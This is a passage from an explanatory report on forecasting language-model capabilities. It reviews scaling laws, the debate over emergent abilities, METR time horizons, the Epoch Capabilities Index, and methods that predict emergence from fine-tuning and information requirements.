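The length of the chosen program is the dataset's epiplexity, which measures the structure that a learner with this much compute can extract. The remaining code length measures what looks random to that learner. The seemingly random billion bits have almost no epiplexity, because the best program that runs within the time limit gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every bit. A different time limit can change the split between structure and noise in the same data.

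On this account, computation can also create usable information. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned from the rules and by playing against itself, without human games. The rules and the training procedure are short, so the finished system contains very little information by the classical definitions. But no player with limited compute could have derived its strategies from the rules. A theory in which all information comes from the training text would leave out the information that computation creates.

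Searching all programs is impossible, so the researchers estimate epiplexity from training runs. Their simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, calculated for the best combination of model size and data at each compute budget. A stricter estimate, based on training one model on another's output, usually gives lower numbers but ranks datasets similarly. The researchers report that epiplexity correlates with how well learning transfers to unfamiliar tasks, and that it helps explain why training on text transfers more broadly than training on images. Epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular task.

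The area estimate can be applied to the Chinchilla formula to see how much information compute buys. If the data term *B*/*D*^*b* traced the whole loss curve, the area above the final loss would be

*D* × (*B*/*D*^*b*) × *b*/(1 − *b*).

With the refitted constants and Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, this is 6.1 × 10¹⁰ nats, or 88 billion bits. That is 1.25 bits for each of the 70 billion parameters, which is below both measured storage limits. Ten times the compute, split equally between parameters and tokens, roughly doubles the information to about 180 billion bits, so each further bit takes more compute than the last.

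This figure is rough because the formula describes the ends of separate runs, and the loss partway through a long run is higher. The figure also comes from the compute law itself, so its agreement with the storage limits shows that the two views are numerically consistent, but not that information is the cause.

### The Shannon scaling law

More training doesn't always leave a model better off after later changes. Developers often round the weights to fewer bits to save memory, and the damage can be greater for models trained on more text. Ouyang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Noisy Channels*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, model this with a formula from communications engineering. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the capacity of a noisy channel as its bandwidth times log₂(1 + signal/noise). Ouyang and colleagues let parameters play the role of bandwidth and training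 tokens that of signal:

capacity = *a* × *N*^α × log₂(1 + *b* × *D*^β / (*c* × (*DN*)^γ + *d* × *D*^δ + *e*)).

The nine letters other than *N* and *D* are constants fitted to results. The loss is assumed to be 1/capacity, but the theorem justifies neither that assumption nor the power laws inside the formula. The assumption also implies that the loss would be zero with unlimited capacity, even though human text is not fully predictable. The formula's form is based on information theory, but the evidence for it has to come from how well it predicts.

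Unlike most of the theories above, this law has passed a test on results left out of the fit. Ouyang and colleagues added noise to the weights of Pythia models and fitted the law to models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on up to 180 billion tokens. They then used it to predict the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model at up to 307 billion tokens. The law explained 85% of the variation, compared with 31% for Chinchilla's formula. But Chinchilla's formula is a weak baseline because it has no term for damage to the weights. An earlier law for rounded weights, also with nine constants, explained 76%.

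On undamaged Pythia models, however, the law explained 99.2% of the variation, the same as a seven-constant extension of Chinchilla's formula. When Ouyang and colleagues fitted only the first half of each model's checkpoints, the extension predicted the rest better, explaining 81% of the variation compared with the law's 61%.

They also fine-tuned the models on maths, question answering and code, and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. At high learning rates, some larger or longer-trained models had a higher loss than smaller or less-trained ones. This loss shows damage to general prediction but doesn't measure how well the models learned the new task.

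In the Shannon law's fit, noise grows faster with the number of tokens (exponent 0.745) than signal does (0.402), even for plain pre-training. If that continued, the loss of any fixed-size model would eventually rise as it trained on more text, whereas in Chinchilla's formula it levels off. In the pre-training runs that Ouyang and colleagues examined, the loss kept falling.

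## How well compute has predicted task performance, and whether past scores predict better

The successful forecasts for ARC Challenge and HumanEval covered tasks that smaller models could already sometimes do. Forecasting is harder when every existing model scores no better than guessing, and researchers have argued since 2022 about why some of these scores later rise so fast.

### Emergence and the scoring rule

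*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rose well above it. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On the MMLU exam questions, models from three families did no better than guessing when trained with 10²² FLOP or less, but did clearly better with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating the scores of smaller models could not have predicted such abilities.

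One of their cases shows how a flat score can mislead people. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the network's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same general design but more training compute, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

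The compute at which scores rose differed between model families. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP for the arithmetic test, four or five times as much as GPT-3. Wei and colleagues warned that better training data could lower the threshold.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. The table extends the earlier ten-token example to any answer with ten independent steps that must all be right.

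| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Whole answers correct | Loss on the answer (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.15 |

A model that gets each step right with probability 0.5 would most likely score zero on a test of 100 multi-step questions. Small models can therefore seem to lack an ability that they have in a weak form.

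Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, and the sudden rise became smooth. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Many of the claimed cases of sudden improvement came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of those cases used one of two all-or-nothing rules, which required the model either to match the answer exactly or to give the right option the highest probability. For LaMDA, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the highest-probability rule with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answers, and the jumps disappeared.

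### What the reply leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models that scored at chance. But they could not tell from this improvement at what scale the scores would start to rise.

The formula for whole answers also assumes that accuracy on each step improves. The loss per step has to fall by about half for that accuracy to rise from 0.8 to 0.9, and then by another factor of about ten for it to reach 0.99. If the loss fell only as fast as Chinchilla's excess loss, the first improvement would take about 70 times the compute, and the second would take about half a million times more. GPT-3's arithmetic improved over a far smaller range of compute. Models must therefore improve at some steps much faster than at predicting text in general, and the scoring rule does not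 explain why.

Some scores also stay flat under continuous measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese exam set and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, regardless of model size. On MMLU and the Chinese exam set, the probability that the models gave to the right answer also stayed flat until that point.

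The Brier score did improve earlier, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models had more information about the answers. On a question with four options, a model that gives 100% probability to an option chosen at random gets an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while a model that gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Becoming less overconfident can therefore halve the score even if the model is no better at identifying the right answer.

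Du and colleagues make a good case that loss predicts performance better than compute does, since models of different sizes with the same loss had almost the same scores. But they found the loss threshold of 2.2 only by training models past it. They also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens, and those stayed near chance on all four benchmarks where improvement came late. A forecaster with only those models would have had no rise in scores to extrapolate, unless fine-tuning had made the ability appear earlier.

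Two training runs with the same compute can end up on different sides of a jump in performance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined small models that were trained on addition and differed only in their random starting point. The results formed two clusters under both exact match and a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. For such a task, compute can predict at most the chance that a run succeeds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes another cause of a real jump, a retrieval problem that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve. Neither result shows how common such tasks are among the benchmarks that forecasters care about.

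*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. A model's internal workings may give some warning of a jump. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that an early internal signal predicted when individual training runs would form induction heads, parts of a network that continue a pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. But the forecast requires a run already under way, so it can't help anyone estimate what a model will do before a developer pays to train it.

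Even where a smooth measure exists, people usually care about the sharp one. For example, a program with one wrong line may be useless. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, which is too late for a forecast.

### How often task-level laws hold

Multiple-choice tests were the hardest cases for the scoring argument, because they have no series of steps whose probabilities multiply. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced where predictability is lost by measuring how well results on each question followed training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about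 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% once the probabilities of the available answers were rescaled to add up to 1. Converting these probabilities to right-or-wrong scores lowered the correlations again.

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict from compute because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one, and standard scaling laws don't cover the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The loss on the right answer has dropped from 5.6 bits to 2.3, as a scaling law would predict, but the model now picks the wrong option.

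*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a pattern, or showed no trend.

Whether a task looked predictable could depend on the details of the experiment. Scores on a common-sense test went up and down as the loss fell with one study's models, but followed a clean scaling law with another's. The text used to measure the loss also mattered. Two training corpora looked equally good for one task when the loss was measured on web text, but one looked much better when it was measured on computer code. The 39% figure therefore applies only to common practice on one collection of models and tasks. Some of the remaining tasks may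 be predictable with a better curve, since the classification counted a sudden S-shaped rise as a failure.

A more controlled study got much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute, with

−log(accuracy) = *A*/*C*^α,

which is the form that OpenAI used for HumanEval. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as zero. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much. Across twelve benchmarks the average error was 2 percentage points, ranging from half a point on a science test to 5.6 points on GSM8K.

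Krajewski and colleagues kept the training method and the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, and they left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, so their success is compatible with the 39% figure. Compute predicts a score well once the score has started to rise, if the developer changes little else. At today's rate, training compute grows by a factor of 6.7 in about 14 months.

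Poor tuning may account for some of the published failures. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted loss laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters while varying hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. They could not fit a usable law with 4 or 16 hyperparameter combinations per model size. With 64 they got a rough law, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. They also rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss and the same pre-training data have equal capabilities, even if their network designs differ. Frontier developers rarely keep their data the same from one generation of models to the next.

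In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) makes the strongest claim against using loss to predict task performance. He tested two older model families, OPT and Pythia, on 250 maths questions from MMLU. As the OPT models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, their loss fell by 31%, but their accuracy stayed at 19% to 20%. He suggests that the models became more confident in wrong answers, and advises users of these families not to expect much benefit from going beyond 1 to 2 billion parameters on such tasks.

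It is too early to call this a ceiling, though. By the six-FLOP rule, training the largest of these models on 180 billion tokens took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of what GPT-3 needed to rise above chance on MMLU, so the models were probably still in the range where scores stay flat as compute grows. The sample is also small, and the results seem to depend heavily on which questions were in it. In a separate test in the same paper, two of the OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU questions before any modification. Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and notes that newer models are considerably more complex.

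### The order in which skills appear

The order in which abilities appear may be easier to predict than when each one appears. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 small tasks, such as copying a word, turning "run" into "running" or translating a word. Some tasks combined others, such as forming "running" and then putting it in capitals. They tracked models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, over up to a trillion tokens of training, and recorded when each model first reached 80% on each task.

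Capabilities appeared in a similar order across models. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and was never below 0.64. Copying came first, and arithmetic with several steps was among the last. Of 76 capabilities that combined simpler ones, 54 appeared no earlier than their parts, as the researchers expected, but 19 appeared before one of their parts and 3 before both.

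The agreement depends on how success is defined. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which a model reached a given share of its own best score. They argue that a weak model can meet that relative standard without being able to do the task.

They could also reconstruct a combined task's learning curve without testing the model on it, using tasks that the model represents internally in a similar way. This explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But the method needs the model's scores on those other tasks at the same point in training, so it doesn't predict a future curve. The order in which skills appear is more useful to forecasters, because a model that can't yet do either part of a task is unlikely to suddenly succeed at the whole. However, the order doesn't show how much compute separates one skill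 from the next.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Developers of leading models change data, methods and post-training at once, so the controlled results above are a poor guide to these models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 scores clearly higher, although Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute. OpenAI does not publish training compute figures for either model.

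A forecast from raw compute would have been far off for GPT-5, according to the formula from Ho and colleagues. GPT-5 is roughly 0.55 units above GPT-4.5 on their scale. They estimate that capability rises by 0.168 for each unit of ln(compute), so with no change in method, that gap would have required e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26, times the compute.

Using effective compute would not have made the forecast accurate. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add an average of 0.297 units a year, or 0.13 over the five months between the two releases, which is only a quarter of the actual gap. The comparison does exaggerate the problem, because GPT-5 was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers, and GPT-4.5 was not. OpenAI already had this method when it released GPT-4.5, and had used it in o1, which came out in 2024.

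Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI could gain more, in the time it had, from extra post-training on a smaller model than from more pre-training. Epoch AI did not expect later generations to keep using less compute, since developers would scale up post-training too. Meanwhile, the relation between pre-training loss and task scores had changed. A two-step forecast with a curve fitted to models with little reinforcement learning would have underestimated GPT-5's scores even if it had predicted the model's loss perfectly.

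Some post-training methods may help only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. In the cases that Wei and colleagues collected, asking a model to write out its reasoning helped with maths only above about 10²³ FLOP, and fine-tuning on instructions made models trained with 7 × 10²¹ FLOP or less worse at new tasks. Other researchers soon got instruction fine-tuning to work on smaller models of a different design. A forecaster therefore can't add the same bonus for post-training to every model.

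Compute at the time of use, or inference compute, also raises scores without any change to the weights. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, ten independent attempts will include a success 65% of the time, provided that someone can recognise it. Krajewski and colleagues fitted this effect for coding problems. For a model with training compute *C* and *k* attempts per problem, they used

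log(−log(pass rate)) = log *A* + α log *C* + β log *k* + δ log *C* log *k*.

The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts depend on training compute, and in the data, models with more training compute gained more from each increase in *k*. The average error was 2.8 percentage points on runs and numbers of attempts not used in the fit. The effect of inference compute is thus predictable in a controlled setting, but a forecast of a benchmark score now has to include how much compute users will pay for per question as well as training compute.

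### Forecasting from other scores

People who favor predicting from past scores argue that if the effect of compute depends on data, methods and post-training, which outsiders can't observe, it may be better to extrapolate from models' measured performance. Scores already reflect all those influences.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, derived scaling laws without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Three measures that combined these scores explained about 97% of the variation. One of them, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% alone, and the other two mostly captured reasoning and programming. Within each family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

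With a single ability *S*, their two main equations are

*S* = θ × log(*C*) + ν and log(score/(1 − score)) = β × *S* + α.

Each family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability, while β and α depend only on the task. Suppose two families have abilities *S* = log₁₀(*C*) − 21 and *S* = log₁₀(*C*) − 22, and a task has β = 1.5 and α = −3. At 10²³ FLOP, a model from the first family has an ability of 2 and scores 50%, while one from the second has an ability of 1 and scores 18%. The second family is less efficient and needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 50%. Ability therefore predicts the score exactly across the two families, whereas compute predicts it badly.

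Because the second equation applies to every model family, Ruan and colleagues could put many more models on one curve than any single family provides. Several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly then followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could fit using models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps) and how much written-out reasoning would help stronger models.

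The agent forecast started from GPT-4's scores on simpler tests. It shows that scores on a few benchmarks that are cheap to run can predict the score on an expensive one, but the model must already exist to take those tests. To predict when a future ability will appear, the forecaster must extrapolate *S* either with compute, which makes the forecast depend again on how efficiently each model family uses compute, or with time.

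A more recent comparison also favours measured performance over general loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* ranks 18 reasoning models from six families on hard exams and programming contests. Ranking them by their loss on web text gave a correlation of only 0.36 with the true order. The researchers then ran each model over worked solutions by stronger models and recorded measures such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's top choices. A formula combining these measures reached a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks it had not seen. The researchers fitted the formula's weights to known scores on other benchmarks, so it is partly a past-scores method. In a separate test within training runs, one of these measures predicted accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of predictions from loss or compute.

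### The Epoch index and METR's time horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies Ho and colleagues' scale to new models as they come out. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and each model a capability. An S-curve then converts the difference between capability and difficulty into an expected score. This puts models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link their benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scored 167 in September 2026.

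Using data to December 2025, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Extending that rate from GPT-5's score gives about 166 for September 2026, one point below the actual figure. This is a good result nine months after the data ended, but it is only one forecast.

An earlier forecast would have done much worse. Epoch AI also finds that progress since April 2024 has been about 90% faster than before, which puts the older rate at about 8 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4's score gives about 153 for September 2026, which is 14 points too low, or about a year's progress at the newer rate. Progress sped up as developers began to train reasoning models, and a forecaster could not have predicted this from the earlier scores.

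A trend over time also assumes that its causes continue. In Ho and colleagues' formula, training compute that grows 5× a year adds 0.27 units of capability annually, and better methods add 0.30. If compute growth slowed to 2.5× a year, its contribution would drop to 0.15 and total progress would slow by about a fifth. A forecaster who tracks chips and spending could predict this slowdown, while one who only extends the trend in past scores would notice it after it had happened.

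An index also has no direct meaning for users. To learn from "167" whether a model can do a particular job, one needs the difficulty of that job on the same scale, and estimating it requires at least one model that sometimes succeeds. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of the form

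probability of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. If *h* is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon does not mean that the model can work reliably for four hours, or that it takes four hours itself.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It finds that the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Starting from GPT-5's figure, the slower rate predicts a horizon of about 7 hours after six months, and the faster rate predicts about 15 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. The faster, more recent rate was therefore more accurate, though METR revised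 its statistical assumptions in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

The choice of trend matters much more over longer periods. To get from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours, horizons have to double 3.8 times. That takes 11 months at the faster rate and two years at the slower one. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, at which rate the same growth would take 15 months.

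METR's present tests may not be able to show which of these is right. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Fitting the curve requires tasks that the best models usually fail, and the set has too few of them. Longer tasks would help, but they are slow to add because METR has to know how long skilled people take to do them, which can mean timing one person for a month.

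## Whether the information needed can be forecast for larger models

Extrapolating past scores works only once some model has begun to succeed at the task. Measuring the information needed could give an earlier warning, because further training can show how far a model is from an ability while its score is still at chance. But this measurement can only be made on an existing model, and forecasts are usually about models that nobody has trained yet.

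*Bits That Count* uses excess description length (EDL), the number of reusable bits a model learns in fine-tuning, to predict when a small adapter will fall behind full fine-tuning of the same model. So far, researchers have not used EDL to predict when an ability will appear. Donoway and colleagues list predicting capability ceilings as an open question. If EDL changes in a regular way as the dataset grows, researchers might be able to estimate the highest score a model can reach from the early part of training. This would forecast only the effect of more data on the same model. To make forecasts for a larger model, researchers would have to measure how the information needed changes across models of different sizes.

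### An emergence law

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) came close to doing this, although they counted training examples instead of bits. They asked whether someone whose models all score at chance can predict when better models will start to succeed. They tested the 3, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's Llama models, on four tasks: GSM8K, MMLU, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). With a few worked examples in the prompt, the smallest model stayed at or very near chance on all four tasks throughout its training, while the two larger models rose above chance.

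They described a model's performance with the formula

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the model's pre-training loss, *B* is the score of a guesser, *A* is the steepness of the rise and *E* is the loss at which the rise begins. As long as *L* is above *E*, the score stays flat. Snell and colleagues used loss instead of compute because models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores, even after fine-tuning. Checkpoints from a single training run could therefore stand in for a whole series of weaker and stronger models.

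Fine-tuning on the task raised *E*, so weaker models began to beat chance, and more examples raised it further. The relation fitted

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*,

where *D* is the number of examples and *k*, α and *C* are constants. Suppose, with invented values, that *k* = 0.1, α = 1 and *C* = 1.7, and that the logarithm is natural. Models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples then start to improve at a loss of 2.39, and models fine-tuned on 100 examples at 2.16. A forecaster whose best model has a loss of 2.1 can observe both of these points. Setting *D* to 5, the number of examples in a typical prompt, predicts that models will start to succeed without fine-tuning at a loss of 1.86.

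The actual procedure had four steps:

1. Take between six and nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model.
2. Fine-tune each one on the full training set and on random subsets of it, often down to a few hundred examples, with two different subsets of each size.
3. Fit both formulas to all the scores together, giving more weight to the smaller subsets because they are closest to the case of interest.
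4. Set *D* to the number of examples in the prompt, which was five to seven, and calculate *E*.

The fit also accounted for a small gain that fine-tuned models get from trivial patterns. On GSM8K, for instance, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%.

### How accurate the law was

Snell and colleagues compared each forecast with the point where the larger models began to improve. For the last column, they repeated the fit without the latest checkpoints to see how far ahead the forecast still worked.

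| Task | Predicted loss (nats) | Actual loss (nats) | Error (nats) | Longest successful lead in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 3.9× |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 4.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.9× |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 2.3× |

They counted an error of up to 0.1 nats as a success, which is fairly generous because a small difference in loss can represent a lot of compute. By their reading of a published chart, the loss of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters was 0.25 nats lower than that of the version with 7 billion. Meta trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model used ten times the compute. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 in compute, and the errors in the table correspond to factors of 1.03 to 1.8.

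Accuracy fell quickly with distance. The MMLU forecast from 4.3 times away was wrong by 0.076 nats, or about a factor of two in compute. Leaving out one more checkpoint raised the error to 0.66 nats, more than twice the gap between the two Llama 2 models. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The error also depended on which fine-tuning examples were used. When Snell and colleagues used only one of the two random subsets of each size, the CommonsenseQA error was 1.557 nats for one choice and 0.035 for the other, so the 0.003 in the table is probably partly due to luck. On MMLU and CoLA, the actual point lay outside the forecast's 90% interval.

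A fourfold lead in compute gives only a few months' notice. If effective compute grows 30× a year, the central estimate, developers cover a factor of 4.3 in about five months and a factor of 1.9 in just over two. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's HumanEval performance across a thousandfold increase in compute, but only for problems that the small models could sometimes solve. When every existing model scores at chance, a few months' notice is still more than extrapolating those scores would give.

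Snell and colleagues repeated the MMLU test with a second series of OpenLLaMA models, trained on different text. The second series began to improve when its loss reached 2.318 nats, and the first when its loss reached 2.226, measured on the same web text for both. Fine-tuning the smallest models of each series predicted 2.311 for the second and 2.254 for the first, which is the right order with small errors. Measuring the models themselves was modestly successful here, whereas compute could not have distinguished the two small models, which had used about the same amount.

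They also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They fine-tuned three Llama 2 models and predicted from the results that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Another way of estimating the uncertainty widened the interval to between 225 and 830 billion. Checking the forecast would require a larger model trained on Llama 2's text, and Meta changed its data for Llama 3.

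### How the information needed changes with size

The emergence law also gives the number of examples that a model with a given loss needs before it starts to improve. In the invented case, a model needs 1,000 examples at a loss of 2.39 but only 100 at 2.16. Morris and colleagues found a similar pattern for trained parameters with TinyLoRA, their method for training very small adapters. Larger Qwen2.5 models reached 95% of their own best performance with fewer trained parameters, and very small adapters improved only the larger models. Morris and colleagues suggest that training a handful of parameters may be enough for many tasks in models with trillions of parameters, but this is a long extrapolation.

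Their results for hard maths problems show how the requirement changed between two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, and the gain is relative to training all the parameters.

| Trained numbers, 3-billion model | Score | Share of full gain | Trained numbers, 7-billion model | Score | Share of full gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32.7% | 0% | 0 | 40.3% | 0% |
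| 16 | 37.1% | 29% | 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 252 | 45.0% | 80% | 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| 504 | 46.1% | 88% | 392 | 54.4% | 95% |
| All | 48.0% | 100% | All | 55.2% | 100% |

How steeply the information needed falls with model size depends on the target. To get nearly 90% of their own gains, the smaller model needed 504 numbers and the larger one 196, a 2.6-fold difference. But to score 48.0%, the smaller model needed all 3.1 billion of its parameters trained, while the larger one passed that score with 13. Forecasters usually care about a fixed score, so the second comparison is more useful to them. It is also an extreme case, because 48.0% was the smaller model's best result and the information needed rises very steeply near a model's ceiling. The same effect appears in the Olmo 3 results, where the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter model's best GSM8K score with less than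 a thousandth of the bits.

Training history can matter more than size. With 196 trained numbers, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths got 29% of its full gain, compared with 87% for the version in the table. Llama models also need about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, so a difference in training could look like an effect of size on a curve that mixes model families.

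*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* compares models that differ more in size. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models that could already follow instructions on 29 reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions, from the model DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter version gained substantial reasoning ability, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved only slightly or got worse. If each trace had 5,000 tokens at half a bit per token, the whole set would contain about 72,500 bits, so the largest model would have needed very little information.

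The 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially when the researchers fine-tuned it using a LoRA adapter with 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the full model. This suggests that it didn't improve simply because fine-tuning could change more parameters.

The smaller models' loss on held-out traces improved even when their scores did not. EDL is calculated from losses, so it could reflect useful learning in a model that still fails the benchmark. Forecasting scores therefore requires knowing the number of bits needed to reach a given score, which EDL alone does not provide.

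Small models can sometimes learn reasoning cheaply. The $9 *Tina* run succeeded with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on one graphics card for less than a day. Success depended on the combination of adapter capacity and starting model. The failure of the two smaller Qwen models thus applies to one method and one kind of starting model, and does not establish a minimum size for reasoning.

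### Combining bits with compute

If the information needed falls in a regular way as models improve, a forecaster could combine it with the growth of effective compute:

1. Choose a task, a target score, one way of counting bits and one stage of training at which to count them.
2. Find the smallest addition that reaches the score for several models with known effective compute.
3. Fit a curve to the results.
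4. Choose a budget of bits, such as a prompt or a dataset of a certain size, and find the effective compute at which the curve falls to that budget.
5. Convert this compute into a date using its growth rate.

Suppose a task needs 100 million bits for a model trained with 10²² FLOP of effective compute and 1 million bits for one trained with 10²⁴. These numbers are invented. On logarithmic scales, the straight line through the two points is

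information needed = 10³⁰ / effective compute,

so a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would need 10,000 bits. The table assumes that each worked solution in a dataset carries 100 bits, and counts the years from the date on which leading models reach 10²² FLOP.

| What someone can add | Budget (bits) | Effective compute needed | Years, at 15× growth | Years, at 30× growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
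| A dataset of 1 million solutions | 100 million | 10²² | 0 | 0 |
| A dataset of 10,000 solutions | 1 million | 10²⁴ | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| A prompt of about 200 words | 10,000 | 10²⁶ | 3.4 | 2.7 |

The forecast gives a separate date for each budget. A company with a large dataset could get the ability out of a model about three years before someone who can only write a prompt. A compute forecast based on default scores would miss this period, because the unmodified models might still fail during most of it. The line never reaches zero bits, so we need a small cut-off to date when the ability appears by default. With a cut-off of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of plain text, the ability would appear by default at 10²⁸ FLOP.

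### What could change the curve

A straight line fits any two points, so the example provides no evidence that the real curve is straight. The emergence law suggests it might not be. If α = 1, each equal drop in loss divides the number of examples by the same factor. But under the refitted Chinchilla formula, each hundredfold rise in compute reduces the excess loss to 44% of its previous value, so the drop in loss between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP is only 44% as large as the drop between 10²² and 10²⁴.

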